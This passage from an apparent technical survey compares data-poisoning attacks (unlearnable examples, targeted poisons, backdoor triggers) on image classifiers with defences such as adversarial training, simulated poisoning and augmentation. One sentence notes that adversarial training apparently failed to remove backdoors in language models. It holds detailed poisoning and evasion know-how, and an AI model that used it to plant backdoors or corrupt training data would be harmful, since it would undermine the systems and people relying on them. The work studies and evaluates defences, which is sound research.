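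EntF keeps that risk high. Wen tracked it during training and found it higher on the poisoned data than on clean data. The proof assumes nothing about how well adversarial training works, so this result does not break one of its assumptions, as Wen says it does. Assuming that adversarial training works well is necessary only to infer high accuracy from the bound.

Adversarial training gives only a weak guarantee against poisons of equal radius, because robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is about 50% even with clean training data. Earlier victims had much higher natural accuracy, but that result applied to particular poisons. EntF exploits the gap between that accuracy and the guarantee by making classes overlap, as Tao and colleagues had anticipated.

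The same thing can happen in the Gaussian model if it contains features of intermediate strength. One example has a strong feature with mean 1 and 100 intermediate features with mean 0.15, all with σ = 1, and ε_p = ε_v = 0.1. The poison moves every feature by 0.1 against the label.

| Training data | Weight on strong feature | Weight on each intermediate feature | Natural accuracy on clean data | Accuracy under attack on the training distribution |
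|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.90 | 0.05 | 94.5% | 84.8% |
| Poisoned | 0.80 | 0 | 84.1% | 78.8% |

The poison lowers each intermediate mean to 0.05, and the victim's training then shrinks these means to zero. The victim loses ten points of natural accuracy even though no feature changes sign. The bound holds in both rows.

A misleading poison can push accuracy to chance or below, as class-targeted poisons do to standard victims, but it stops working once the victim no longer relies on the false pattern. A poison that only removes useful features does less damage because the victim can still learn from the features that remain. It also adds no false pattern for a larger training radius to suppress, which explains why increasing the radius doesn't restore the lost accuracy.

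### How far a planted pattern needs to exceed the victim's radius

Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023), in *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, work out when a planted pattern can survive adversarial training. They consider every point within ε_v of a poisoned training image, with that image's label, and call this the adversarial training set. If a linear classifier can separate the whole set, the victim can fit it without using the content of the images. For N images with d pixel values each, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and C classes, they prove three results:

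- **Ratio.** If exp(−dε_v²/8) + exp(−d/50) ≤ 1/(2NC), some poison with one pattern per class and a radius of at most 4ε_v makes the adversarial training set linearly separable.
- **Gap.** If patterns of radius γ already make the poisoned images separable, a poison of radius ε_v + γ keeps them separable when the victim trains at ε_v. A γ of order √(log(NC)/d) is enough.
- **Minimum size.** Suppose that a linear model's hinge loss is at least μ₁ on the clean data and at most μ₂ < μ₁ on separable poisoned data, with a constraint on its weights. Then the largest perturbation is at least μ₁ / (2μ₂(C − 1)).

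The proof of the gap result starts with a class pattern whose coordinates are all +γ or −γ and increases the magnitude of each coordinate by ε_v, keeping its sign. The adversary can cancel this increase but not the original pattern. The proof covers a narrower case than the theorem's wording suggests, because it uses one classifier, which scores an image by its product with each class pattern.

The condition on the ratio result is demanding. For CIFAR-10, with d = 3,072, N = 50,000 and C = 10, it holds only if ε_v is at least about 48/255, which would allow the poison a radius of more than 190/255. For full-size ImageNet, with images of 224 × 224 pixels, the corresponding figures are about 9/255 and 35/255. Zhu, Yu and Gao treat the success of 8/255 poisons against victims trained at 2/255 as confirmation, but their theorem doesn't apply to CIFAR-10 at those radii. The experiments are informative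 anyway. They trained victims without random crops or flips, with ε_p = 8/255:

| Poison | ε_v = 0 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random colours in 16 regions, one pattern per class | 19.86% | 29.57% | 72.13% | 77.03% | 72.65% | 62.78% |
| Error-minimizing noise | 10.09% | 10.13% | 69.92% | 76.53% | 72.13% | 61.70% |
| REM | 25.30% | 28.50% | 46.01% | 76.69% | 72.19% | 53.34% |

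At 8/255 the three poisons give nearly the same accuracy, which suggests that none of them has much effect. At 2/255 error-minimizing noise limits the victim's accuracy to 10.13%, whereas Fu and colleagues' victim reached 71.43% with crops and flips. Random transformations seem to strengthen the defence considerably at small radii, as the REM ablations also suggested.

Zhu, Yu and Gao point out that separability is sufficient for a successful poison but not necessary. A linear model classifies only 78.49% of REM images correctly, yet REM works at 4/255.

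Their framework also explains why planted patterns fail at equal radius. When ε_v ≥ ε_p, the clean images are part of the adversarial training set, so a linear classifier that separated the set would also classify every clean image correctly. But the linear network they trained on clean CIFAR-10 reached only 46.53% accuracy. EntF avoids this limit because it isn't designed to make the data separable.

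### Harming standard and robust victims together

Wen found that as the surrogate's radius ε_s rises, EntF gets stronger against a robust victim and weaker against a standard one. It works well against the robust victim anywhere from 2/255 to 8/255. At ε_s = 0, the perturbations look like noise and reduce a standard victim's accuracy to chance, while at larger radii they follow the shapes in the image.

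If only natural accuracy matters, the victim can therefore respond to EntF by dropping adversarial training. When Zhu, Yu and Gao retested the attack, the victim reached 73.61% accuracy with adversarial training, close to the original result, and 83.10% with no defence. Their own defence, which takes less compute than adversarial training, gave higher accuracy than either.

The hybrid attack addresses this by using several surrogates at once:

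maximize over δ: ‖h₀(x + δ) − μ_y,₀‖₂ + Σᵢ λᵢ ‖hᵢ(x + δ) − μ_y,ᵢ‖₂, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε_p

Here h₀ belongs to a standard surrogate, and the other two surrogates have training radii of 2/255 and 4/255. The weights λᵢ balance the terms. A simpler version averages perturbations made separately on standard and robust surrogates. With ε_p = 8/255, CIFAR-10 victims reached these accuracies:

| Training data | ε_v = 0 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | Victim's best choice |
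|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.59% | 90.31% | 84.88% | 73.78% | 94.59% |
| REM | 25.59% | 46.57% | 84.21% | 85.76% | 85.76% |
| Adversarial poison | 9.91% | 88.98% | 83.11% | 71.31% | 88.98% |
| Adversarial poison, hybrid version | 4.16% | 82.74% | 78.65% | 67.17% | 82.74% |
| EntF, averaged | 22.86% | 82.30% | 77.19% | 66.70% | 82.30% |
| EntF, joint optimization | 12.93% | 76.55% | 74.30% | 65.75% | 76.55% |

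Joint optimization reduces the damage at 8/255 by less than three points and makes the poison highly damaging to the standard victim. The last column matters most to a victim that can choose its radius freely, and there the hybrid lowers accuracy by 18 points. However, that column covers only four radii. Ordinary adversarial poisons lose most of their effect at 1/255, and a victim might also find a better radius against the hybrid between 0 and 4/255. It would need clean test images to identify that radius.

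### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

MI-UE, the attack by Zhu, Miao and colleagues, does slightly more damage than EntF at equal radius, leaving the victim with 70.56% accuracy, and much more at smaller victim radii. EntF still lowers the accuracy of a victim trained at 4/255 by about 15 points, so Zhu, Miao and colleagues are too harsh in calling it ineffective at those smaller radii.

MI-UE's surrogate has standard training, which weakens Wen's argument that the key to poisoning a robust victim is to modify robust features, found with a robust surrogate. MI-UE also weakens the idea that a poison must entangle the classes, as EntF does, because it does nearly the opposite by drawing the images of each class together and separating the classes. By the bound, its victim must still make errors on at least 29% of similarly poisoned images under attack. The poison therefore keeps adversarial risk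 high although it isn't designed to, and nobody has explained how.

*Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) explicitly aims to raise the Bayes error, the lowest error that any classifier could achieve on a distribution. This aim is similar to that of entanglement. An adversarially trained victim reaches 74.5% accuracy, which the paper reports as 21.5 points below training on the original data. That baseline uses standard training, so the gap includes the accuracy normally lost to adversarial training, which is around ten points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The drop caused by the poison itself is probably closer to EntF's.

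Other recent poisons either fail at equal radius or have reported results that don't show whether they work there. The linear-surrogate noise of Liu, Chen and Zhang leaves a victim trained at 8/255 with 79.25% accuracy, compared with 80.59% on clean data. In *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) optimize changes to pixels and colours together on an ensemble of pretrained models, and report lower average accuracy across seven defences than with twelve earlier poisons. That average doesn't show how well the poison works against adversarial training in particular. They also add the colour changes partly to make the noise more intense, so the total perturbation may exceed the radius a victim would be trained at.

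## Adversarial training against targeted poisons and backdoors

A targeted poison makes the victim misclassify one test image, which the poisoner chooses in advance and doesn't alter. A backdoor makes the victim give a chosen answer to any image that contains a trigger, such as a small patch that the poisoner also put on some training images. Unlike availability poisons, both attacks leave the victim accurate on other images, so a test on clean data doesn't reveal them. The poisoner usually changes only a few percent of the training set.

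The bound that helps adversarially trained victims against availability poisons is of little use against targeted poisons and backdoors. It limits the average error on clean data, which barely changes when a targeted poison causes one image to be misclassified, and it doesn't cover images with a backdoor trigger because they aren't clean data.

### Simulating the poisoner during training

For a target image x_t and a wrong label y_t, the poisoner's objective is

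minimize over δ: L(F(x_t; θ(δ)), y_t)

where θ(δ) are again the victim's learned parameters. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, run an attack of this kind inside the victim's own training loop. The victim doesn't know the real target, so it uses its training images as stand-ins. For each batch, it does the following:

1. Split the batch at random into stand-in poisons and stand-in targets. Each image becomes a poison with probability s, usually 0.75.
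2. Choose a wrong label for the targets, namely the most common label among the poisons.
3. Perturb the poisons for five steps, so that training on them would push the current model toward the wrong label on the targets.
4. Put the batch back together and train on all of it with the original labels.

Step 3 usually uses gradient matching. This attack perturbs the poisons until their training gradient points in the same direction as the gradient that would train the model to mislabel the target.

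Ordinary adversarial training perturbs each image to raise the loss on that image. In this method, the victim perturbs some images for their effect on others and leaves the rest unchanged. The model doesn't have to predict the same label everywhere within a radius of every image, which is probably why this method reduces accuracy less.

The victim can compute its simulated poisons on its own current model, but a real poisoner needs a surrogate. Geiping and colleagues found that poisons worked best when the poisoner trained the surrogate with the victim's defence and settings, and much worse when the surrogate was trained without the defence.

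### Success rates and costs

The main tests used ResNet-18 victims trained on CIFAR-10. The poisoner changed 1% of the training images by up to 16/255 in most of the targeted attacks, and 5% in the hidden-trigger attack, which makes the poisons' internal features resemble those of images with a patch.

| Attack | What the victim trains | Success, no defence | Success, victim simulates the same attack | Success, victim simulates gradient matching |
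|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | Whole model, from scratch | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| MetaPoison | Whole model, from scratch | 69.5% | 10% | 10% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Whole model, pretrained | 80% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Last layer only | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| Poison Frogs | Last layer only | 100% | 15% | 0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | Last layer only | 55.6% | 24.8% | 3.3% |

Training against simulated gradient matching also protects against the other attacks. But most of the results come from 20 trials each, so a measured attack success rate of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. The MetaPoison test used ready-made poisons that weren't adapted to the defence.

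Against gradient matching, the defence lowered clean accuracy from 92.01% to 88.32% and raised training time from 16 minutes to over four hours. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, retested the defence on 100 published sets of gradient-matching poisons with a radius of 8/255. The attack's success rate fell from 25% to 0% at s = 0.75 and to 4% at s = 0.25, where accuracy was one point below the undefended model's. These poisons weren't adapted to the defence either. Without a defence, lengthening training from 40 to 200 epochs raised the attack's success rate from 25% to 45%, so a defence that works in a short run may not work as well in a long one.

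Ordinary adversarial training also stops targeted poisons, at a higher price. Geiping and colleagues compared the methods against Bullseye Polytope when the victim trains only the last layer:

| Defence | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.97% |
| Adversarial training, ε_v = 8/255 | 5% | 77.80% |
| Adversarial training, ε_v = 16/255 | 5% | 58.98% |
| Simulated poisoning, s = 0.5 | 70% | 89.83% |
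| Simulated poisoning, s = 0.75 | 10% | 88.64% |

Adversarial training with a victim radius ε_v of half the poison radius ε_p is enough to defend against these attacks, as it was for many availability poisons. A poisoner can get past ordinary adversarial training by adding adversarial noise while computing the poisons, but Geiping and colleagues found that this helps only when ε_v is smaller than ε_p. Robust error-minimizing noise relies on the same idea and has the same limit.

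Visible patches are harder to simulate. Geiping and colleagues put a 4 × 4 patch on 5% of the training images, using either random coloured noise or a Firefox logo. The noise backdoor worked 70% of the time and the logo backdoor 80%. When the victim trained with random noise patches, the rate fell to 30% for the noise but only to 66% for the logo. Training with patches cut from other training images lowered both rates to about 26%, with almost no loss of accuracy. Optimizing the simulated patch took six hours and hardly helped, so the victim gained more from realistic patches than from worst-case ones.

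### What changes in feature space

Bullseye Polytope surrounds the target with poisons in the model's feature space. Geiping and colleagues plotted 500 such poisons. In an undefended model, the poisons gathered around the target and the model classified them by their training label, so it gave the target that label too. In the defended model, the poisons no longer gathered around the target, and the model classified those that came near it as the target's true class, despite their training label.

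The plots show single attacks in a few dimensions, but another test supports them. Geiping and colleagues trained a model with the defence, froze its features, and retrained the last layer on poisoned data without any defence. The attack succeeded in 20% of trials, compared with 10% under the full defence and 100% with none, so most of the protection came from the features.

### Backdoors that adversarial training makes easier to plant

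Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, found that ordinary adversarial training can make a model more vulnerable to backdoors. They put a small sticker in the bottom-right corner of some training images of one class, kept the correct labels, and used no surrogate. The sticker covered 3 × 3 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 21 × 21 on ImageNet, and the poisoning rate was 5%.

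| Dataset | Victim radius | Clean accuracy, standard / adversarial | Backdoor success, standard | Backdoor success, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.1% / 98.8% | 17.2% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 90.0% / 79.3% | 64.1% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | 8/255 | 72.4% / 55.5% | 3.9% | 65.4% |

Attack success rose from 15.2% to 88.9% with a poisoning rate of 1% on CIFAR-10, and from 31.1% to 69.8% with a single-pixel trigger. Weng and colleagues also saw the increase with ℓ2 adversarial training, larger networks and a CIFAR-10 victim radius of 16/255.

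Adversarial training also interfered with two filters that use a network's activations to find poisoned images. At poisoning rates of 5%, 1% and 0.5% on CIFAR-10, about 50%, 10% and 5% of the images they removed were poisoned. If the rates refer to the whole training set, 50%, 10% and 5% of the target class carried the trigger, so the filters did no better than removing images of that class at random. However, the comparison networks with standard training were trained on mislabelled poisons, which are easier to detect, so adversarial training may not fully explain the filters' poor results.

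A third defence reconstructs the trigger from the trained model and teaches the model to ignore it. This cut the sticker's success rate against the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model from 99.9% to zero.

### Trigger type, norm and radius

In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) showed that this trade-off depends on the trigger and on how the victim trains. They tested patches and whole-image triggers against four kinds of adversarial training, including spatial adversarial training, which moves pixels to new positions instead of changing their values. Later work often repeats the trade-off as a general rule nonetheless, as *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) does.

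| Trigger | Victim's training | Clean accuracy | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 patch | Standard | 94.8% | 100% |
| 3 × 3 patch | ℓ∞, 12/255 | about 80% | 100% |
| 3 × 3 patch | ℓ∞, 16/255 | about 70% | near 0% |
| 3 × 3 patch | Spatial | 84.2% | 3.0% |
| Blended cartoon image | Standard | 94.5% | 98.5% |
| Blended cartoon image | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 87.2% | 4.6% |

After spatial training, the blended-image attack, which mixes a picture of Hello Kitty into the whole photograph, still succeeded about 80% of the time. Training with random changes was a much weaker defense than training with adversarial ones. At similar clean accuracy, the patch attack succeeded 45% of the time after training with random movements, and the blended-image attack succeeded 57% of the time after training with random noise.

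A victim doesn't know which trigger to expect, so Gao and colleagues combined ℓ∞ adversarial training at 2/255 with spatial adversarial training. Across seven triggers on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate fell from 97.2% to 2.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.4% to 81.6%.

They also tried to break adversarial training with hidden poisons optimized on a surrogate that they repeatedly retrained adversarially. The attack succeeded less than 3% of the time against a victim adversarially trained at 8/255, even with a poison radius of 16/255. This is weak evidence that hidden poisons cannot break adversarial training, because the same attack succeeded only 25% of the time against a standard victim at a poison radius of 8/255 and 49% at 16/255.

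At a victim radius of 16/255, Weng and colleagues report 100% success with patches, while Gao and colleagues report almost none. The amount of poison may explain the difference. If the poisoning rates refer to the whole training set, half of the target class had the trigger in Weng's experiment and only 5% in Gao's.

By the shrinkage rule, a victim keeps a feature only if its average shift across the class exceeds ε_v. If the trigger changes a pixel by half its range, the average shift is about 64/255 in the first case and 6/255 in the second. The rule gives the right outcome for both at 16/255, but it matches only roughly, because Gao and colleagues' patch survived until 12/255 rather than 6/255. The two cases also used different networks and patches.

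### Large triggers and faint triggers

Weng and colleagues argue that an adversarially trained victim can't rely on fragile features, so it learns robust ones, such as a sticker that always appears with the same label. Their evidence was saliency maps, which show the pixels that most affect a prediction. One NeurIPS reviewer objected that this analysis used only one image. The NeurIPS meta-review (2020) gave a narrower conclusion, that robust models rely on different features and therefore tend to pick up triggers consistent with a class.

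The Gaussian model shows how this could work. Suppose a sixth of the training images contain a trigger in otherwise empty coordinates, always pointing toward the label. A trigger of size T then moves each coordinate's training mean by T/6. At test time, the poisoner adds the trigger for class +1 to images of class −1. The table gives the share of these images that the victim assigns to class +1, ignoring the extra variation that arises because only some training images have the trigger.

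| Trigger | Standard victim | Victim with ε_v = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| One coordinate, moved by 3 | 11.3% | 62.0% |
| 1,200 coordinates, each moved by 0.3 | 100% | 15.9% |

Against the standard victim, the large trigger has to outweigh the strong feature and all the weak ones. Adversarial training removes the weak features, which supplied three quarters of the evidence for the right class, but lowers the trigger's weight only from 0.5 to 0.4. The faint trigger averages 0.05 per coordinate over the training data, so adversarial training reduces its weight to zero. Its size in any one image is three times the victim's radius, but its weight depends on the average.

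The contrast between patches and blended images under ℓ∞ training fits this account. Gao and colleagues first tested the patch with correct labels and the blended image with wrong ones, but the pattern held when both had wrong labels. Another of Weng and colleagues' triggers also fits, although they call it non-robust. It sets the blue channel to zero in a small region. People hardly notice the change, but an adversary limited to 8/255 can't undo it where the original blue value is high.

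A trigger's size and spread aren't enough to predict how adversarial training will affect it. Adversarial training also raised the success rate of Weng and colleagues' watermark trigger, from 13.4% to 46.8% on ImageNet. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Koffas and colleagues, 2025) used a barely visible perturbation of the whole image that contains features of the target class. Adversarial training lowered the attack's success rate only from 98.0% to 89.7% on ResNet-18 and from 81.1% to 64.3% on DenseNet-121. A trigger that resembles the class's own features may survive because the victim must learn those features anyway. But the poisoner in this attack also controls the original training and prunes the neurons that would reveal the backdoor, which may partly explain its durability.

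Making the trigger in the training data stronger can weaken a backdoor attack, even under standard training. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) used mislabelled poisons and varied the trigger's strength in the training data while fixing it at test time. As the training trigger got stronger, success against a ResNet-18 rose to a peak and then fell. In their theory, a very strong trigger makes the poisoned images so easy to classify that they stop influencing the model. The best direction for a trigger was one in which natural images vary least. They didn't test adversarial training. It could move the peak, because its inner search keeps the loss on easy images from becoming as small as it does under standard training.

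Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, studied a method related to ℓ2 adversarial training that penalizes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a stronger penalty made backdoors less successful but also reduced clean accuracy. Weng and colleagues found that ℓ2 adversarial training itself made backdoors more successful. Granziol's poisons had wrong labels, so the victim had to learn to associate the trigger with a label that didn't match the rest of the image, and the penalty makes this harder. With correct labels, the trigger and the rest of the image both predict the same class. This may explain part of the difference between the results, but nobody has tested the effect of changing only the labels.

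Adversarial training can also leave a backdoor in place because its inner search doesn't find it. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026), untargeted PGD on backdoored models caused many errors but didn't favour the backdoor's class, and most images weren't close to the region of inputs that activates the backdoor. Training on such perturbations provides little signal for unlearning the trigger.

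Some recent results are more favourable. In *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025), a backdoor succeeded every time under standard training and at most 5% of the time under adversarial training. The victim's adversarial loss on its training data also rose with the share of poisoned images, which could help warn of poisoning. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports fairly stable protection across five triggers for models that locate objects in images.

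*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment on language models in which adversarial training did not reliably remove backdoors and sometimes made the models better at recognizing the exact trigger.

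## Partly poisoned data, pretrained victims and cheaper defences

Most tests of availability poisons use the same three conditions, which favour the poisoner. Every training image is poisoned, the victim starts from random weights, and its only defence, if any, is adversarial training. Victims usually do better when any of these conditions changes.

### Mixing poisoned and clean images

A scraper who collects photographs from many places will get some unaltered ones. The poisoned ones might then harm the model or just be useless to it. Comparing a victim trained on the mixture with one trained on the clean part alone shows which. If the mixture gives lower accuracy, the poison does harm. If accuracy is the same, the poisoned images add nothing, which is enough for someone who only wants to keep their own photographs from being useful.

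Fu and colleagues made this comparison for robust error-minimizing noise (REM), with ε_p = 8/255 and ε_s = 4/255. In one case they poisoned 80% of CIFAR-10 and trained the victim adversarially at ε_v = 2/255:

- With all 50,000 images clean, the victim reaches 92.37%.
- With only the 10,000 clean images, it reaches 83.37%.
- With the 10,000 clean and 40,000 poisoned images together, it reaches 82.98%.
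- With all 50,000 images poisoned, it reaches 30.69%.

The 40,000 images would have added 9.00 points to the victim's accuracy if they had been clean. Poisoned with REM, they lowered it by 0.39 points, which could easily be chance. REM therefore made the images it poisoned useless but did almost no harm to the model. With ordinary error-minimizing noise, the victim reached 91.14%, so the poisoned images still provided 86% of the gain they would have provided if clean.

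The same calculation works for other radii and for ADVIN, the attack in *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2021). The figures below are natural accuracies for victims adversarially trained on CIFAR-10. In the mixture, 80% of the images are poisoned.

| Poison | ε_p | ε_v | All images clean | Clean 20% alone | Mixture | Value kept by poisoned images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
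| Error-minimizing noise | 8/255 | 2/255 | 92.37% | 83.37% | 91.14% | 86% |
| REM | 8/255 | 2/255 | 92.37% | 83.37% | 82.98% | −4% |
| REM | 8/255 | 4/255 | 89.51% | 79.41% | 88.09% | 86% |
| REM | 16/255 | 4/255 | 89.51% | 79.41% | 79.00% | −4% |
| REM | 16/255 | 8/255 | 84.79% | 73.21% | 80.05% | 59% |
| ADVIN | 32/255 | 8/255 | 85.14% | 73.98% | 80.57% | 59% |

REM makes the poisoned images useless to the victim when the poison radius is four times the victim's radius, but not when it is twice as large. Yet at the smaller ratio (ε_p = 8/255, ε_v = 4/255), REM looked strong when every image was poisoned, holding the victim to 48.16% accuracy. Tests with fully poisoned data thus overstate how well REM protects part of a dataset. The result also depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-100, with 80% of the images poisoned and the same radii as in the worked example, the poisoned images kept 21% of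 their value.

ADVIN mainly attacks robust accuracy, and its poisoned images contribute less to that measure. Training on the clean 20% alone gives 35.15% robust accuracy, and adding the poisoned images raises it to 37.92%. Fully clean data gives 51.71%, so the poisoned images provide about a sixth of the gain that clean ones would. The hypocritical noise of Tao and colleagues also targets robustness, but its images provided about half the gain of clean ones when they made up 90% of the training set. Neither attack made the victim less robust than training on the clean part alone.

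Standard victims show the same pattern. Fowl and colleagues mixed their adversarial poisons with clean data in four proportions:

| Clean share | CIFAR-10, clean part alone | CIFAR-10, mixture | ImageNet, clean part alone | ImageNet, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82.30% | 85.34% | 45.18% | 47.81% |
| 20% | 87.90% | 88.23% | 53.48% | 54.24% |
| 50% | 92.48% | 92.20% | 62.79% | 61.20% |
| 80% | 93.90% | 93.65% | 64.65% | 63.95% |

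The poison does the most harm when half of ImageNet is clean, and even then the drop is only 1.59 points. When clean images are scarce, the poisoned ones help slightly.

The Gaussian model doesn't predict this. If 80% of the examples carry an adversarial poison of radius 0.1, the average mean of each weak feature is −0.03, and a standard victim that weights features by their averages would have a clean accuracy of about 26%. A deep network can weight features differently in different images, using the poisoner's pattern where it is present and the natural features where it is absent. It has to learn the natural features because nothing else fits the clean training images. Clean test images don't contain the pattern, so the network classifies them by their natural features.

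If this explanation is right, the share of poisoned images within a class matters more than their share of the whole dataset. A face-recognition test by Fowl and colleagues supports this. They perturbed all the photographs of the people they wanted to protect and no one else's. Accuracy on the protected people fell from 86% to 8%, or to 16% with error-minimizing noise, so the clean photographs of other people apparently didn't help the victim model recognize them. Someone whose older, unaltered photographs are already online should expect much weaker protection.

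### What adversarial training costs the victim

The accuracy that adversarial training costs on clean data grows with the difficulty of the dataset. Fu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 models on clean data at several radii:

| Dataset | Standard training | ε_v = 4/255 | ε_v = 8/255 | Loss at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.66% | 89.51% | 84.79% | 9.9 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.27% | 64.50% | 58.27% | 18.0 points |
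| ImageNet, first 100 classes | 80.66% | 66.62% | 53.12% | 27.5 points |

The last loss is close to the 28-point fall that Fowl and colleagues cite for all of ImageNet. Both figures come from older, fairly small networks, so they are a poor guide to what a large current model would lose.

In Fu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, the victim's adversarial training uses ten PGD steps per batch, so each update takes 11 gradient computations instead of one. A full run of 40,000 batches takes about 440,000 gradient computations, while training the poisoner's REM surrogate takes about 2.8 million. Making the noise for the ImageNet subset took 51.2 hours on four GPUs. However, the poisoner does this only once per dataset, while every victim that wants to use the data has to run its own adversarial training.

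A victim that could tell its data was clean could avoid these drawbacks. Zhu, Yu and Gao propose two tests for detecting poisoned data. The first trains a two-layer network on the data and measures how much of it the network fits, which is 57.33% for clean CIFAR-10, 97.52% for an adversarially poisoned version and 99.41% for a version poisoned with REM. The second subtracts half the pixel range from every training image, trains a ResNet-18, and measures its accuracy on held-out images without the shift. The shift destroys most of what a network can learn from clean images but barely affects the poisoner's pattern, so accuracy is 49.08% on clean data and 99.10% on REM.

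With a threshold of 70%, the second test detects REM when 60% of the images are poisoned (73.06%) but not when 40% are (60.92%). Missing the poison at 40% does little harm to the victim, because the clean images already give it most of its accuracy.

### Augmentation and compression

Common data augmentations don't remove these poisons. Against class-targeted adversarial poisons, Fowl and colleagues obtained 8.11% accuracy with Cutout, 10.09% with CutMix, which pastes patches of one image into another, and 15.86% with Mixup, which blends images and their labels. Gaussian smoothing gave 11.94%. Adding noise to the training gradients, a technique from privacy research, gave 24.61%.

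Stronger changes to the images work better. Qin, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning the Unlearnable*, keep the min-max form of adversarial training but replace the small perturbation with an augmentation T from a set A:

minimize over θ: E[ max over T in A of L(F(T(x); θ), y) ]

UEraser approximates the maximum loss by sampling. For each image, it draws five random combinations of fractal brightness changes, shuffled colour channels and standard augmentations, and trains on the version with the highest loss. After an initial period, it draws only one. These changes can be far larger than 8/255 but leave the object recognizable. On clean CIFAR-10, UEraser reaches 93.66% accuracy, about one point below standard training. It needs more passes through the data, but the five versions can run in parallel, whereas PGD steps must run one after another.

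Zhu, Yu and Gao observe that simple networks can fit poisoned data. They adversarially train a two-layer network on the poisoned images, use that network once to compute noise that raises its loss, and add the noise to the images. The victim then trains on these images with random crops, colour changes and occasional conversion to greyscale. Computing the noise on the small network is more than three times as fast as on a ResNet-18.

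Image shortcut squeezing, which Liu, Zhao and Larson proposed in 2023, is simpler still. The victim converts its images to greyscale, compresses them as JPEGs or reduces their colour depth before standard training.

Zhu, Yu and Gao compared the methods on CIFAR-10. The last two columns show their own defence, first without and then with the noise from the small network.

| Poison | No defence | Adversarial training | Squeezing | UEraser | Augmentation only | Augmentation and noise |
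|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimizing noise | 10.09% | 84.00% | 85.24% | 86.37% | 75.62% | 88.01% |
| Random colours in 16 regions | 19.86% | 85.78% | 67.11% | 82.66% | 77.20% | 93.51% |
| Adversarial poison | 7.19% | 84.75% | 84.36% | 47.46% | 56.96% | 61.19% |
| REM | 25.30% | 81.06% | 83.84% | 78.39% | 79.21% | 79.28% |
| EntF | 83.10% | 73.61% | 77.02% | 87.40% | 90.84% | 88.17% |

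All three defences that need less computation than adversarial training remove most of REM's effect. Qin and colleagues found a larger advantage over adversarial training, with UEraser scoring 91.02%, squeezing 80.78% and adversarial training 49.17%. However, they fixed the victim's radius at 4/255, which REM is usually designed to withstand, and this put adversarial training at a disadvantage. UEraser's lower score in the retest may reflect shorter training, since Qin and colleagues say that even its faster version needs more than 150 epochs on CIFAR-10.

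Adversarial poisons have nearly the opposite weakness. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training at only 1/255 removed most of their effect, but UEraser leaves the victim at 47.46% accuracy. The two kinds of poison evidently depend on different properties of the data, and a poison's surviving one defence is no evidence that it will survive another. A defender who doesn't know which poison is in the data might still prefer adversarial training, because its worst result in the table (73.61%) is higher than the worst result of any other defence. It is also the only one of these defences designed to make the victim robust at test time.

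Qin and colleagues also tested LSP, the linearly separable synthetic noise, directly. Adversarial training in the ℓ2 norm, at half the poison's radius, reached 80.15% accuracy with LSP-poisoned data and 81.24% with clean data. It therefore removes almost all of this poison's effect, as the results for similar patterns suggested.

A poisoner can try to account for the victim's augmentations, as REM accounts for adversarial perturbations. Qin and colleagues made error-minimizing noise that accounted for UEraser's augmentations. It reduced the accuracy of a victim trained with UEraser only from 93.38% to 90.79%, and it was weaker against a standard victim, whose accuracy rose from about 21% to 44%. This is encouraging for the defence, but Qin and colleagues adapted only ordinary error-minimizing noise.

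### What the cheaper defences reveal about robust noise

REM's pattern survives perturbations of 4/255, but it need not resemble the robust features of natural photographs, such as an object's shape. In Qin and colleagues' tests, greyscale conversion was the most effective form of squeezing against REM. Greyscale leaves shapes intact, so much of REM's signal must lie in differences between the colour channels. The conversion removes these differences, which an adversary limited to a small change per pixel can't do.

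Some of the signal also seems to be fine detail. Fu and colleagues smoothed images carrying REM with ε_p = 16/255 before adversarial training, using three kinds of 3 × 3 filter. Smoothing raised accuracy from 36.37% to between 62% and 69% at ε_v = 8/255, but only from 28.31% to between 34% and 40% at ε_v = 4/255. Blurring therefore weakens the pattern enough for a strong adversary to remove the rest, but not enough for a weak one.

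On its own, the noise from the two-layer network barely helped against REM, raising accuracy from 25.30% to 25.69%. Adding it to the augmentations changed accuracy by only 0.07 points against REM, but raised it by 12 points against ordinary error-minimizing noise. A small network can fit data poisoned with REM, but attacking that network doesn't disrupt the signal that the ResNet-18 victim uses.

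Models trained on REM-poisoned images recover to around 80% accuracy when the images are converted to greyscale, so the natural features are still in the images, and REM mostly adds a signal that is easier to learn.

### Victims with pretrained weights

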